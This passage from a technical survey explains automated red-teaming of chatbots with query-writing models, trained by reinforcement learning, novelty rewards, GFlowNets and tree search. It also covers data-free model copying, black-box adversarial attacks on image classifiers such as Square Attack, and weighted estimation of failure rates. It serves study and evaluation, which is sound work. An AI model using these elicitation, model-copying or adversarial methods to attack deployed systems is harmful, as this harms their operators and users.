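The few-shot writer's prompt also included five of those questions as examples. The program drew each example with a probability proportional to e^(r/T), where r is the classifier's score for the reply and T was 0.1. A question with a score of 1 was therefore about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn as one with a score of 0. For the supervised writer, Perez and colleagues trained Gopher for one pass on the questions that had caused failures, so that it wouldn't memorise them.

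The fourth kind started from the supervised writer and went through the reinforcement-learning loop. Its reward was −log(1 − r), which keeps growing as the classifier's score r approaches 1. The reward is 0.7 when r is 0.5 and 4.6 when r is 0.99. Three versions were trained, each weighting the KL penalty by α and the reward by 1 − α. The ratio α/(1 − α) corresponds to β, and was 0.67, 0.54 and 0.43 in the three versions.

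| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 70.5% |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 7.1% | 66.8% |
| Supervised | 8.7% | 9.0% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 23.3% |
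| People paid to provoke chatbots | 11.7% | 35.6% | 69.1% |

The strongest writer had a lift of about 11 over the zero-shot baseline, but its questions were extremely repetitive. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of them, because the chatbot tended to reply badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it. If a prober fixed that one weakness, the writer might become almost useless. The version with the strongest penalty had a lift of only 3.8, but its questions were nearly as varied as the supervised writer's.

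Including examples in the instruction can work as well as mild reinforcement learning. When Perez and colleagues used a smaller, seven-billion-parameter Gopher and took the examples almost entirely from the worst cases, 13.4% of the questions drew offensive replies. This needed no training, and 79.1% of the three-word sequences were distinct, the same as without examples. But 36.1% of the questions were themselves offensive, so many of these failures came from openly provoking the chatbot. The strongest reinforcement-learning writer openly provoked it much less often.

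All three guided writers relied on the 500,000 answers to the zero-shot questions. Lee and colleagues object that a prober with a limited number of queries can't make that many. Finding another 18,444 failures would take the zero-shot writer another 500,000 queries and the strongest trained writer about 44,000, plus whatever its training used. Guiding a writer this way therefore makes sense only for a prober who wants very many failures or can reuse the writer on other targets.

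Plain sampling is also easy to redirect. Perez and colleagues changed the instruction to ask for questions about phone numbers, and 3,206 of the replies to 100,000 questions contained a phone number. They counted these replies by searching for text in the format of a phone number, so the count didn't depend on a learned judge. The same approach with home addresses produced one match, apparently an invented address.

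A model that writes queries can also respond to the target within a conversation. In another experiment, Gopher played the user for up to eight turns, with all the earlier replies as input each time it wrote. When Gopher was instructed to provoke the chatbot, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the conversation went on. Gopher's weights never changed, so the only guidance came from the conversation.

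### Why writers repeat themselves

If every failure earned the same reward, the ideal writer would produce failing queries more often than the original writer but in the same proportions. However, reward models give graded scores, and a small β magnifies the differences. Suppose the original writer is equally likely to produce either of two queries, which earn 0.99 and 0.89. The ideal writer produces the first 1.5 times as often as the second with β = 0.25, and 148 times as often with β = 0.02, even though the difference in score may be meaningless.

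Training adds another problem, which researchers call *mode collapse*. The writer learns only from the queries it samples. When one succeeds, its probability rises, so the writer samples it more often and earns the full reward each time. Other queries that would work just as well lose probability before the writer has sampled them.

A larger β slows the collapse but also keeps the writer close to a model that was never good at finding failures. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, tried several values and found that larger ones gave more varied queries but fewer failures, and that no value did well on both. They also raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to as much as 2.0, which makes the writer's choice of words more random. This increased variety, but by much less than their own method did.

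### Rewarding novelty

Hong and colleagues' method pays the writer for queries unlike its earlier ones. It adds two kinds of term to the objective:

E[R(y) − λ_E log π(x|z) + Σᵢ λᵢBᵢ(x)] − β·D_KL(π(·|z) ‖ π_ref(·|z)).

The term −log π(x|z) is an entropy bonus. It is large for queries the writer rarely produces, so it encourages randomness. The λs are weights, and each Bᵢ is a novelty reward. One novelty reward falls as the query shares more word sequences with earlier queries. The other falls as the query's embedding gets closer to theirs, so it also falls for paraphrases. Both are measured against everything the writer has produced during training, so a query gets a smaller novelty reward each time the writer repeats it.

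That memory seems to matter. The entropy bonus keeps no record of past queries, so a writer can earn it by choosing at random among the same ten forever. When Hong and colleagues used the bonus alone, it slightly increased variety of meaning but not of wording. The novelty rewards improved both, and all three terms together gave the most varied queries.

The model that wrote the queries in these experiments was GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, which was very small by 2024 standards. When the target's task was to continue a film review, the novelty rewards made queries more varied without reducing the number of toxic replies. With two targets trained to follow instructions, they also increased the number of toxic replies. Hong and colleagues suspect that failures were harder to find with these targets, which gave an advantage to a model that kept exploring. The weights λ still need tuning,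 because too much reward for novelty leads the model to produce novel queries at the expense of finding failures.

A *GFlowNet* (generative flow network) learns to sample each query with a probability proportional to its reward, while ordinary reinforcement learning tries to maximise the average reward. Suppose only three queries have nonzero rewards, of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6. Without a penalty, a writer that always sends the first query gets the highest possible average. A GFlowNet should send the three queries 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the time. How strongly it favours high-scoring queries depends on how the prober converts the classifier's scores into rewards.

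*Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) applies this method to query writers and adds a second training phase to smooth the result. It reports that earlier methods either produced queries with little variety or failed to find effective ones, even with explicit rewards for novelty. The GFlowNet's queries worked on a wide range of targets and transferred well between them. A prober with a limited number of queries could therefore train the writer on a cheap open model and send only the finished queries to the expensive target.

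### Learning what counts as a failure

All these methods assume that the prober already has a reward model. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, argue that if a classifier can already recognise bad outputs, the developer can use it to filter them and has less need to search for the queries that cause them. Hong and colleagues reply in effect that filtering every answer takes a lot of computation, since the model may have to generate several answers before one passes, and none may pass. But the objection holds for failures that no existing classifier recognises, and Casper and colleagues start with those failures.

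The prober begins with only a rough idea of what a failure would look like. It samples many outputs from the target, divides their embeddings into clusters and takes an equal number from each, so that common kinds of output don't crowd out rare ones. People then label this sample, and the prober trains classifiers on the labels. Finally, a model is trained to write queries by reinforcement learning. Its reward combines the classifiers' confidence with a bonus for queries that differ from others in the same batch.

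In the main experiment, the researchers looked for false statements by GPT-3. They asked it for interesting facts and had people label 20,000 of the results. They found that many statements were opinions, vague or too obscure to judge, so they used three labels: true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, and neither. Each statement received two labels, which agreed 60.5% of the time. By these labels, 60% of the statements were true, 22% false and 18% neither.

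After the writer was trained, the classifiers marked as false 74% of the outputs it elicited, compared with 30% of the original sample. Its queries had converged on American politics, and the outputs resembled political misinformation.

For comparison, Casper and colleagues trained a second set of classifiers on CREAK, an existing collection of about 11,500 true and false claims. The writer did even better against these classifiers, which marked 95% of the outputs it elicited as false, up from 61% of the original sample. But the outputs had no apparent tendency to be false. Many were toxic or described violent events without making any claim that could be true or false. CREAK has only two labels, so its classifiers had to label such text true or false, and the writer found text that they labeled false.

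The classifiers trained on GPT-3's outputs were harder to fool than the CREAK classifiers, apparently because their training data came from the target model and included text that makes no checkable claim. Accuracy on held-out examples would not have predicted this. The CREAK classifiers were right on 78% of true claims and 75% of false ones, while those trained on GPT-3's outputs were right on 90% of true statements, 44% of false ones and 19% of those that were neither.

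Replacing the human labellers with ChatGPT failed in much the same way as using CREAK. ChatGPT agreed with people on only about a quarter of the statements they had labelled false, and a writer trained on ChatGPT's labels also elicited outputs with no apparent tendency to be false.

Even the successful run leaves some doubt, because its 74% comes from the classifiers and not from people. Only about three of the training statements labelled false touched on politics or politicians. Casper and colleagues take this as evidence that the classifiers had generalised well. But training a model to write high-scoring queries also pushes it towards subjects on which the classifiers have seen little data, where they are most likely to be wrong.

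A second experiment searched for toxic text from GPT-2-xl, using an existing toxicity classifier instead of human labellers. Less than 1% of the target's unprompted sentences were toxic, compared with 31% of its replies to the writer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because an untrained writer's queries might also have produced more toxic text than no query. The prober also used the target's internal activations to choose varied samples and compute the diversity bonus, so the test wasn't strictly black-box.

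Both experiments needed the diversity bonus. Without it, the writer in the GPT-3 test produced the same query 61 times in 100. In the GPT-2-xl test, the writer produced queries made up almost entirely of two common words, and none of those queries led to a toxic reply.

### Rewards for harmless replies

False alarms become more damaging as targets fail less often. Suppose a target fails on 1 query in 10,000, and the reward model detects every failure but also flags 1 harmless reply in 1,000. About ten of every eleven flagged replies are then harmless, and a writer that learns from the flags will mostly learn to trigger false alarms.

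Something like this may have happened when Hong and colleagues tested a chat version of LLaMA 2. Its developers had trained it with human feedback to avoid toxic replies and had reported a toxicity rate of 0% on a fixed set of test prompts. The novelty-seeking writer found 196 queries whose replies the classifier marked as toxic, which Hong and colleagues present as evidence that such training isn't enough to make a model safe. But the four replies printed in the main part of the paper are polite and confused. One, which the classifier rated 94% likely to be toxic, explains that a language model can't become a doctor. Only one, which denies that a cook has a personal life, could pass for an insult.

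A novelty reward doesn't correct such errors, and may lead to more of them by pushing the writer toward unfamiliar text. Perez and colleagues recommend using an unreliable classifier only to collect candidates, which people or other classifiers then check. Missed failures are harder to deal with, because the writer gets no reward for them and shifts to other queries. Lowering the classifier's threshold for a failure catches more of them but also causes more false alarms.

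### Steering a writer without training it

*ProbeLLM* avoids some of these problems by asking only questions whose answers can be checked. GPT-5.2 writes the questions and can use web search and a Python interpreter to work out the correct answers. The method does not train GPT-5.2, but uses a search tree to choose what it sees.

The search begins with benchmark questions that the target got wrong. Each point in the tree, called a node, holds one question, its correct answer and the target's answer. To write the next question, the program starts at the top and repeatedly moves from a node u to whichever node v below it has the highest value of

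p̂(v) + β√(ln N(u)/N(v)).

N is the number of new questions that have come from a node or its descendants, and p̂(v) is the share of those that the target got wrong. As in the upper confidence bound, a larger β favours nodes that the program has tried less often. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty.

The program keeps two such trees and chooses between them by the same rule. In one, the writer sees a representative question from each existing cluster and has to find a different topic. In the other, the writer makes small changes to the selected question, such as replacing a name, to see whether the failure recurs. After each answer, the program updates the counts along the path it took.

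The paper tested 12 models with starting questions from five benchmarks, and the error rates on the new questions ranged from 31% to 90%. It compares the method with two others on Llama 3.1 8B, again with GPT-5.2 as the writer:

| Starting benchmark | ProbeLLM | AutoDetect | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 75% | 45% | 35% |
| MBPP (programming) | 90% | 46% | 38% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 86% | 67% | 46% |
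| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 71% | 38% | 44% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 78% | 56% | 40% |

PAIR's final success rate was between 89% and 99%. It rewrites a query repeatedly until one version works, so nearly every run can end in success even if most of its queries fail.

Neither rival is an unguided baseline, which would require GPT-5.2 to write from randomly chosen nodes with the same tools and starting questions. Perez and colleagues came close to such a comparison with the smaller Gopher. Its questions drew offensive replies 5.4% of the time when it saw almost random examples, and 13.4% when it saw almost only the worst cases. For ProbeLLM, the nearest evidence is that error rates rose with depth in the tree on four of the five benchmarks. That suggests the search helps, but the high error rates could also be due in large part to using a strong model with good tools to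 test a small one.

The evidence on variety is better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the benchmark failures formed 4 clusters of about 60 questions each, while ProbeLLM's formed 19 clusters of about 13 each. Both sets contain roughly 240 clustered failures, so ProbeLLM didn't get more clusters simply by finding more failures. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the benchmark failures formed 2 clusters and ProbeLLM's formed 11. Each new question cost less than $0.10 on average, including checking the answer.

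### Generators that look for disagreement

A prober who wants to copy a model can also train a generator, and this is the standard approach when there are no suitable inputs to send. In *data-free* copying of image classifiers, a generator G turns random numbers z into an image, and both the target T and the copy C classify it. The prober then trains the two networks towards opposite ends:

min over C, max over G, of E[ℓ(T(G(z)), C(G(z)))],

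where ℓ measures how far apart the two answers are. The generator learns to produce images on which the copy and the target disagree, and the copy learns to agree with the target on them. As the copy improves on one kind of image, the generator moves to another. In principle, this finds the copy's confident mistakes, which uncertainty sampling tends to miss.

To improve the generator, the prober needs to know how a small change to an image would affect the disagreement. For the copy, they can calculate this exactly, but the target's weights are hidden. They have to estimate it by nudging the image x a small distance ε in a random direction u and sending it again:

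(L(x + εu) − L(x))/ε,

where L(x) is the disagreement on x. An image has thousands of pixel values, so one direction gives a very noisy estimate, and each extra direction costs another query. If the target returns only labels, a small nudge usually leaves the label unchanged, and the estimate says nothing about how the target would respond to a larger change.

Training the generator and the copy can take millions of queries. Suppose each round updates the generator once and the copy five times, using 256 new images for every update. If each image takes two queries in a generator update and one in a copy update, a round takes 1,792 queries, and 10,000 rounds take about 18 million.

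According to Oliynyk and colleagues, attacks with artificial inputs usually need millions of queries. Nearly all such attacks in their survey of 44 papers also lack a separate method for choosing among the generated images. Their own attack uses Stable Diffusion images and produces comparable copies of the target model with about a hundredth of the queries, because it doesn't have to train a generator on the target's answers.

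## Searching around one input for an error

Changing an image slightly and sending it again is a technique from the older problem of finding *adversarial examples*. A prober starts with one image that the target classifies correctly and looks for a change, too small for people to notice, that makes the target err. Researchers have compared random and guided queries for longer on this problem than on any other in black-box probing, mostly with classifiers for ImageNet photographs. They usually set a fixed limit on the size of the change, allow up to 10,000 queries per image and use a target that returns its scores.

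Let f(x) be the target's highest score for any wrong class on image x, minus its score for the right class. f starts below zero, and the target misclassifies the image once f rises above zero. A prober who could see the target's weights would compute the gradient ∇f(x), which lists how fast f rises with each pixel value, and move the image in that direction.

### Measuring a slope with queries

As in data-free copying, a black-box prober has to estimate slopes by slightly changing the image. Once they know f(x), one more query gives the approximate slope u·∇f(x) in a direction u of length 1. This works only if small differences in score are reliable, and defences such as the one in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) aim to make them unreliable. Measuring one pixel value at a time gives the whole gradient, but Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry calculate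 in *Prior Convictions* (2018) that this takes 268,204 queries for Inception-v3, a widely used image classifier. The prober would have to repeat these measurements after every step.

Most searches therefore try only a few random directions. If u₁ to u_q are at right angles to one another, the estimate is

ĝ = Σᵢ (uᵢ·∇f(x))uᵢ,

which is the part of the gradient that lies in the directions tried. Over a full set of d perpendicular directions, where d is the number of pixel values, the squared slopes add up to the squared length of the gradient. No random direction is likelier than another to have a large slope, so each accounts for an expected share of 1/d, and q of them account for q/d. This share is also the squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient. Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, prove that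 for smooth functions the guaranteed progress of a step is proportional to it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 input values, so 100 random directions capture about 0.07% of the gradient's squared length. Trying 200 directions doubles both the progress and the number of queries per step. The total number of queries therefore hardly depends on q, the number of directions tried per step, but grows in proportion to d.

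But the estimate doesn't have to be good. Ilyas and colleagues took a single step in which a random fifth of the pixel values moved in the right direction and the rest moved up or down at random. More than 60% of the images then fooled the classifier.

### What a prober knows about images

Ilyas and colleagues also proved that the best random method of the time, natural evolution strategies (NES), was close to optimal for a prober who knows nothing about the gradient. To do better, the prober needs prior knowledge, and they found two kinds. The first comes from earlier steps, because the gradients at successive steps had a cosine of about 0.9. The second is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, so the prober can divide the image into square tiles and change each tile as a unit. Tiles of 4 by 4 pixels reduce d from 150,528 to 9,408, and 100 directions then capture about 1.1%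 of the part of the gradient that the tiles can express.

Their method keeps a running guess v at the gradient. In each round it shifts v slightly both ways along a random direction and uses one query for each shifted version to see which points more steeply uphill. It then moves v towards the better version and changes the image along v. Because v carries over between rounds, it serves as a very simple surrogate. The table gives the results for Inception-v3 with a limit on the change to each pixel value.

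| Method | Average queries | Failures | Average queries on images that NES solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 22.2% | 1,735 |
| Running guess | 1,781 | 11.6% | 1,214 |
| Running guess and tiles | 1,117 | 4.6% | 703 |

On the images that NES solved, the search guided by the running guess alone needed 30% fewer queries than NES. The first column doesn't show this saving because it averages over successful searches only, and the guided search succeeded on many hard images that NES never solved. Many papers in this field report averages over successes only, which can make a method with more failures look faster than it is.

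### Borrowing a gradient from another model

A prober can also compute a gradient on another classifier trained for a similar task. This surrogate is usually a public model that was not trained on the target's answers, and computing its gradient requires no queries to the target. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient, it captures 0.1² = 1% of the true gradient's squared length, about as much as 1,500 random directions.

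Suppose the prober measures the slope along the surrogate's gradient and along q random directions perpendicular to it. If D is the squared cosine between the two models' gradients, the expected share is

D + (1 − D)·q/(d − 1).

With D at 1% and 100 random directions, the share is 1.07%, compared with 0.07% without the surrogate. Cheng and colleagues show that the share never falls below q/d, however bad the surrogate is. The extra query is worthwhile if D is larger than 1/d, the expected share of one more random direction. For this image, that means a cosine above 0.0026. A surrogate whose gradient points in exactly the wrong direction is as useful as a perfect one, because the measured slope is negative and the prober can reverse direction. A surrogate is useless when its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target's.

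An earlier method, from Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019) in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, tilts every random direction towards the surrogate's gradient:

u = √λ·v + √(1 − λ)·ξ.

Here v is the direction of the surrogate's gradient and ξ is a random direction perpendicular to it. With λ = 0 the prober ignores the surrogate, and with λ = 1 the prober follows only the surrogate. The method estimates the cosine as it runs, using one query along v to measure the slope and, every ten steps, ten random queries to estimate the length of the gradient. It then computes the best λ from a formula. For Inception-v3 and 50 directions per step, the formula sets λ to 0 when the cosine is below about 0.002. When the cosine is above about 0.019, the method uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged and skips the 50 queries.

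They tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit on the total squared change to each image. The table gives the average number of queries per success, and every method in it succeeded on at least 97.7% of the images.

| Directions | Inception-v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random and surrogate, computed λ | 745 | 331 | 265 |
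| Random, on tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| Random and surrogate, on tiles, λ fixed at 0.5 | 1,047 | 634 | 552 |
| Random and surrogate, on tiles, computed λ | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The surrogate saved 43% of the queries for Inception-v3 and 61% for ResNet-50, the target most like ResNet-152. Using tiles without a second model saved 30% to 50%. Adding the surrogate to a search that already used tiles saved a further 29% to 46%.

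### When the surrogate misleads

The fourth row of that table shows that giving the surrogate too much weight can be worse than not using one. With λ fixed at 0.5, the search on tiles needed more queries than it did with no surrogate, for all three targets. Cheng and colleagues also found that the surrogate's gradient became less useful as the search went on, probably because the first steps use up the directions on which the surrogate and the target agree. The computed λ adjusted for this by falling during the search, which a fixed λ can't do.

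Following the surrogate alone is even riskier, because nothing corrects the search if the surrogate's gradient leads to a region where the target makes no errors.

The surrogate and the target may also be too different. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, ran four earlier methods that learn in advance, from surrogates or from images, what successful changes look like, and allowed each 100 queries per image. The best of them, MCGAttack, succeeded on 82.6% of images for ResNet-50, using about four queries on average. It succeeded on 49.4% for ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, and on between 21% and 32% for two transformers and two state-space models, which process images quite differently. Some of these targets may be harder to fool, but the weakest method, AdvFlow, which learns only from images, fell by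 fewer percentage points, from 18.6% for ResNet-50 to between 3% and 8% for those four models. Measured in percentage points, at least, much of the advantage of learning from surrogates had gone.

A prober with several surrogates can measure how far to trust each one. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) does this for targets that return only labels. Random directions all have about the same cosine with the true gradient, so the method uses only the sign of the slope along each. Surrogates' gradients can differ widely in quality, so the method estimates the slopes along them more precisely and gives the better ones more weight.

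If no public model resembles the target, the prober can train a surrogate on the target's answers. Li, Yi and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Efficient Black-Box Attack by Active Learning*, chose the queries for this by entropy or margin sampling with a rule for diversity, and reported needing more than 90% fewer queries on small images. But that reduction appears to be relative to an earlier procedure that doubled its queries in every round, not to random selection. Ilyas and colleagues note that training a surrogate tends to take more queries than estimating gradients directly. It becomes more attractive if the prober wants to attack many images, because the same surrogate can be used for all of them.

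### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, with no surrogate model or gradient estimate, and outperformed the leading surrogate-free methods of the time. The search starts by adding random vertical stripes, one pixel wide, to the image. At each step, it proposes a new colour shift for a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it reduces the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the other classes. The squares shrink on a schedule fixed in advance.

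This search uses each answer to decide whether to keep a change, so it isn't strictly random sampling, but it never learns which changes to propose. The table compares it with the running-guess method on tiles, with each pixel value allowed to change by at most 5% of its range.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running guess and tiles, average queries | 957 | 727 | 394 |
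| Square Attack, average queries | 197 | 73 | 31 |
| Running guess and tiles, failures | 3.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Square Attack, failures | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

SignHunter, the closest competitor, estimates only the signs of the gradient and needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries as Square Attack. For VGG-16, Square Attack's median was a single query, so for at least half of the images the random stripes alone were enough, and the search used no feedback.

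The choice of proposals explains most of this. Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the same search on ResNet-50 with scattered pixels instead of squares and an independent random sign for each pixel, and it needed 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced the average to 153, and giving each square a uniform colour shift reduced it to 73. Using a uniformly random start instead of stripes raised it to 91. They suggest that squares work well because a convolutional network processes an image through small square filters, and among shapes of a given area, a square fits the most filter positions. The designers had therefore built into the random distribution some of what a guided search would have to learn from the model's answers.

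The comparison leaves out methods that use surrogates. The average of 265 queries for ResNet-50 with a surrogate isn't directly comparable with Square Attack's results, because that test allowed a total change to the input more than twice as large as Square Attack's test did under the same kind of limit.

Square Attack also works on models with gradient masking, where the gradient is a poor guide to the nearest errors. On one such classifier of handwritten digits, an attack that used the true gradient and 100 random restarts left the accuracy at 59.8%. The running-guess method left it at 80.1%, while Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 16.7% with Square Attack. A better gradient estimate, whether from more queries or a surrogate, would not have closed that gap.

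Newer work suggests that learning from the answers to the prober's own queries can still help. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, train a surrogate from scratch for each image to predict the score of a proposed change. The surrogate has one hidden layer of six units. The program draws proposed changes from a normal distribution with a separate mean and spread for each pixel value. It starts with only five random warm-up queries. After every query, it updates the surrogate 40 times and the distribution 120 times without making further queries.

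Against a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the method took 107 queries on average, compared with 147 for Square Attack, and both always succeeded. On ImageNet, its median for a vision transformer was 22.5% lower than Square Attack's, but its average was slightly higher. Krone and colleagues tuned their method's settings on the CIFAR-10 target but ran Square Attack with its suggested settings, so the 27% saving on CIFAR-10 may be overstated.

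### Committing to one wrong class

Many searches try only to lower the probability of the right class. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the probability they remove can spread over the 999 others without any of them becoming the most probable. In *Opportunistic Target Selection*, Tariolle and Yger (2026) tested a simple remedy in which the search runs as usual for a few steps, then picks the most probable wrong class and uses the rest of its budget to raise that class's probability.

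The experiment used 100 images for each of five standard classifiers, with up to 10,000 steps per image. The gain was largest for ResNet-50. Early commitment raised the success rate there from 43% to 70% for SimBA, a random search that adds or subtracts one fixed pattern at a time, and from 81% to 94% for a version of Square Attack that uses only the score for the right class. Both results were within a percentage point of the success rate when the search was given in advance the class that the ordinary search would end up in. Three of the other four classifiers were easy enough to attack that early commitment made little difference.

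Committing the search to a random wrong class reduced success on ResNet-50 to 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack, far below the results with no commitment. Choosing a good class needed almost no exploration. In a test with a larger budget, SimBA succeeded 79% of the time with the runner-up class on the unaltered image, which took one query to find, and 80% with exploration. Square Attack succeeded 96% of the time with either method and 99% with five steps of exploration, a difference of three images. Switching from exploration to a single class at any point between 5 and 500 steps worked about equally well.

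Commitment didn't help searches that already track the leading wrong class. Square Attack normally does this by comparing the right class with the leading wrong one at every step, and it succeeded on 98.7% of images with or without commitment. Tariolle and Yger had removed that comparison to isolate the effect of commitment, so their result isn't an improvement on the standard Square Attack. The running-guess method did slightly worse with commitment, at 34% instead of 37% across the five classifiers, though the difference was not statistically significant.

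Commitment also gave no benefit on two adversarially trained models, which were trained on altered images to make them harder to fool. SimBA succeeded on 22% to 28% of 50 images and Square Attack on 56% to 70%, with no significant difference between ordinary search, early commitment and advance knowledge of the class. For the larger model, Tariolle and Yger found that on nearly every image the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or failed after using the whole budget. Only nine or ten images fell in between, where a better direction could have saved queries or turned a failure into a success.

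## Estimating failure rates and group disparities

The raw failure rate among guided queries can be far too high as an estimate of the model's overall failure rate. In one pool that Lee and colleagues tested, it was about 13 times the rate among random queries. To get an unbiased estimate from guided queries, the auditor has to know how likely the method was to draw each query and correct for that probability.

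### Weighting guided queries

Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the distribution the auditor cares about, such as a random draw from a pool of user messages. Let q(x) be the probability that the guided method draws x, which statisticians call the *proposal distribution*. The result y is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. *Importance sampling* gives every query the weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x) and estimates the failure rate as

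r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ w(xᵢ)yᵢ.

If the method draws an input five times as often as random sampling would, a failure on that input counts as one fifth of a failure. This weighting offsets the oversampling, so the expected value of r̂ is the true rate r even if the surrogate behind q is wrong. This requires only that q(x) be above zero wherever the target can fail. Acquisition rules that always send the highest-ranked candidate violate this condition because they give every other input a probability of zero, and no weighting can correct the resulting estimate.

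The proposal does affect the variance. If f(x) is the probability that the target fails on x, then

Var(r̂) = (1/n)[Σₓ p(x)²f(x)/q(x) − r²].

Suppose a tenth of the inputs fail 10% of the time and the rest fail 0.1%. The true failure rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%. An auditor who draws half the queries from the risky tenth will see failures in 5.05% of all queries on average. To correct for the oversampling, the auditor weights failures in the risky tenth by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and other failures by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted estimate has an expected value of 0.5 × 10% × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1% × 1.8 = 1.09%, which matches the true rate.

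| Queries from the risky tenth | Raw failure rate | Weighted rate | Variance compared with random sampling | Standard error with 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (random sampling) | 1.09% | 1.09% | 1.00 | 0.33 points |
| 50% | 5.05% | 1.09% | 0.32 | 0.19 points |
| 92% | 9.18% | 1.09% | 1.00 | 0.33 points |
| 1% | 0.20% | 1.09% | 9.3 | 1.00 points |

The variance is smallest when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f(x). Here that means drawing 53% of the queries from the risky tenth, so an even split is almost ideal. Making q(x) proportional to p(x)f(x), without the square root, puts 92% of the queries in the risky tenth and gains nothing over random sampling, because the few failures found elsewhere then have a weight of 10.9 each.

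The last row of the table shows the case where a surrogate wrongly rates the risky tenth as safe and draws only 1% of the queries from it. Each failure found there has a weight of ten, but each query has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing one. With 1,000 queries, 37% of auditors will see no such failure. Their estimates will be around 0.09%, a twelfth of the true rate, and the standard errors they calculate from their samples will also be misleadingly small. The rule of three doesn't apply here because it assumes random draws.

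A simple protection is to draw half the queries at random from the whole pool and compute the weights from the combined probabilities. No weight can then exceed two, so the variance can't be much more than twice that of random sampling. In the example, this lowers the variance with the wrong surrogate from 9.3 times that of random sampling to 1.8 times, and raises it with the good surrogate only from 0.32 to 0.41.

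### Active testing

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar et al., 2021) applied importance sampling to model evaluation. It addresses cases where the target's predictions are easy to obtain but the correct answers are hard to obtain, as when a specialist has to label every medical scan. The auditor trains a surrogate to predict the correct answer and compares its predictions with the target's. To estimate accuracy, the auditor samples each input with a probability proportional to the surrogate's estimate of how likely the target is to be wrong on it.

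The auditor never labels the same input twice, so the pool shrinks with every draw and the simple weights need an adjustment. If the pool has N inputs and the auditor will label M of them, the input drawn at step m, with probability q, gets the weight

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

When an auditor labels 100 queries from a pool of 1,000, the first query drawn gets a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be chosen as under random selection, and 1.90 if it was half as likely. If the auditor labels the whole pool, every weight is one and the estimate is the pool's exact average.

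Kossen and colleagues draw inputs in proportion to the expected loss, which is the expected size of the target's error. They start from the case where the auditor already knows every loss, and sampling in proportion to the true losses gives the exact answer from a single draw. When the surrogate is unsure whether an answer will pass or fail, sampling in proportion to the square root of the expected loss works better, as the example above shows. Their method still needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to reach the same precision for image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, it needed about half as many.

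These savings came from surrogates trained on the target's own training data, which an outside auditor rarely has. The choice of surrogate also mattered a good deal. Using the target's own uncertainty takes the least compute, but it almost never selects inputs on which the target is confident and wrong. In a test with a network trained on 250 Fashion-MNIST images, this method did worse than random selection. A random forest, a model built from many decision trees, did best, although it took less compute than the other models trained as surrogates. Kossen and colleagues attribute this to the forest making different mistakes from the network. They also gave every input a minimum chance of selection, which keeps the weights bounded when the surrogate is badly wrong.

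Rules for choosing inputs that work well for training a model can work badly for testing one. Active learning often avoids inputs whose correct answer is inherently noisy, because more labels won't make them predictable. But the target's errors on those inputs still count towards its error rate, so a tester has to sample them. In one comparison, a popular active-learning rule that ignores such noise gave less precise estimates than simple predictive uncertainty did.

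An alternative to weighting is to fill in the missing results with the surrogate's predictions. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) uses labels to improve the surrogate and then averages its predicted losses over the whole pool. The estimate varies less from run to run if the surrogate is good, but any error in the surrogate carries over directly into the estimate. Huang and colleagues also estimate performance this way, and report needing 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods to get within 1% of the true value.

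### Cheaper surrogates for language models

Retraining a surrogate after every label is impractical when both the surrogate and the target are large language models. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) instead put a few labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt and had it predict the answer for every input in the pool. Because the surrogate is never updated, the auditor computes its predictions once and uses them for the whole test.

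The target models were two sizes of Llama 2, with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, and later the small Gemma 3 model. The main tests used four classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews or detecting hate speech, with up to 400 labels. The median reduction in error compared with random selection was 32% across these settings. Reductions of 25% to 50% were typical, and the largest were about 80%.

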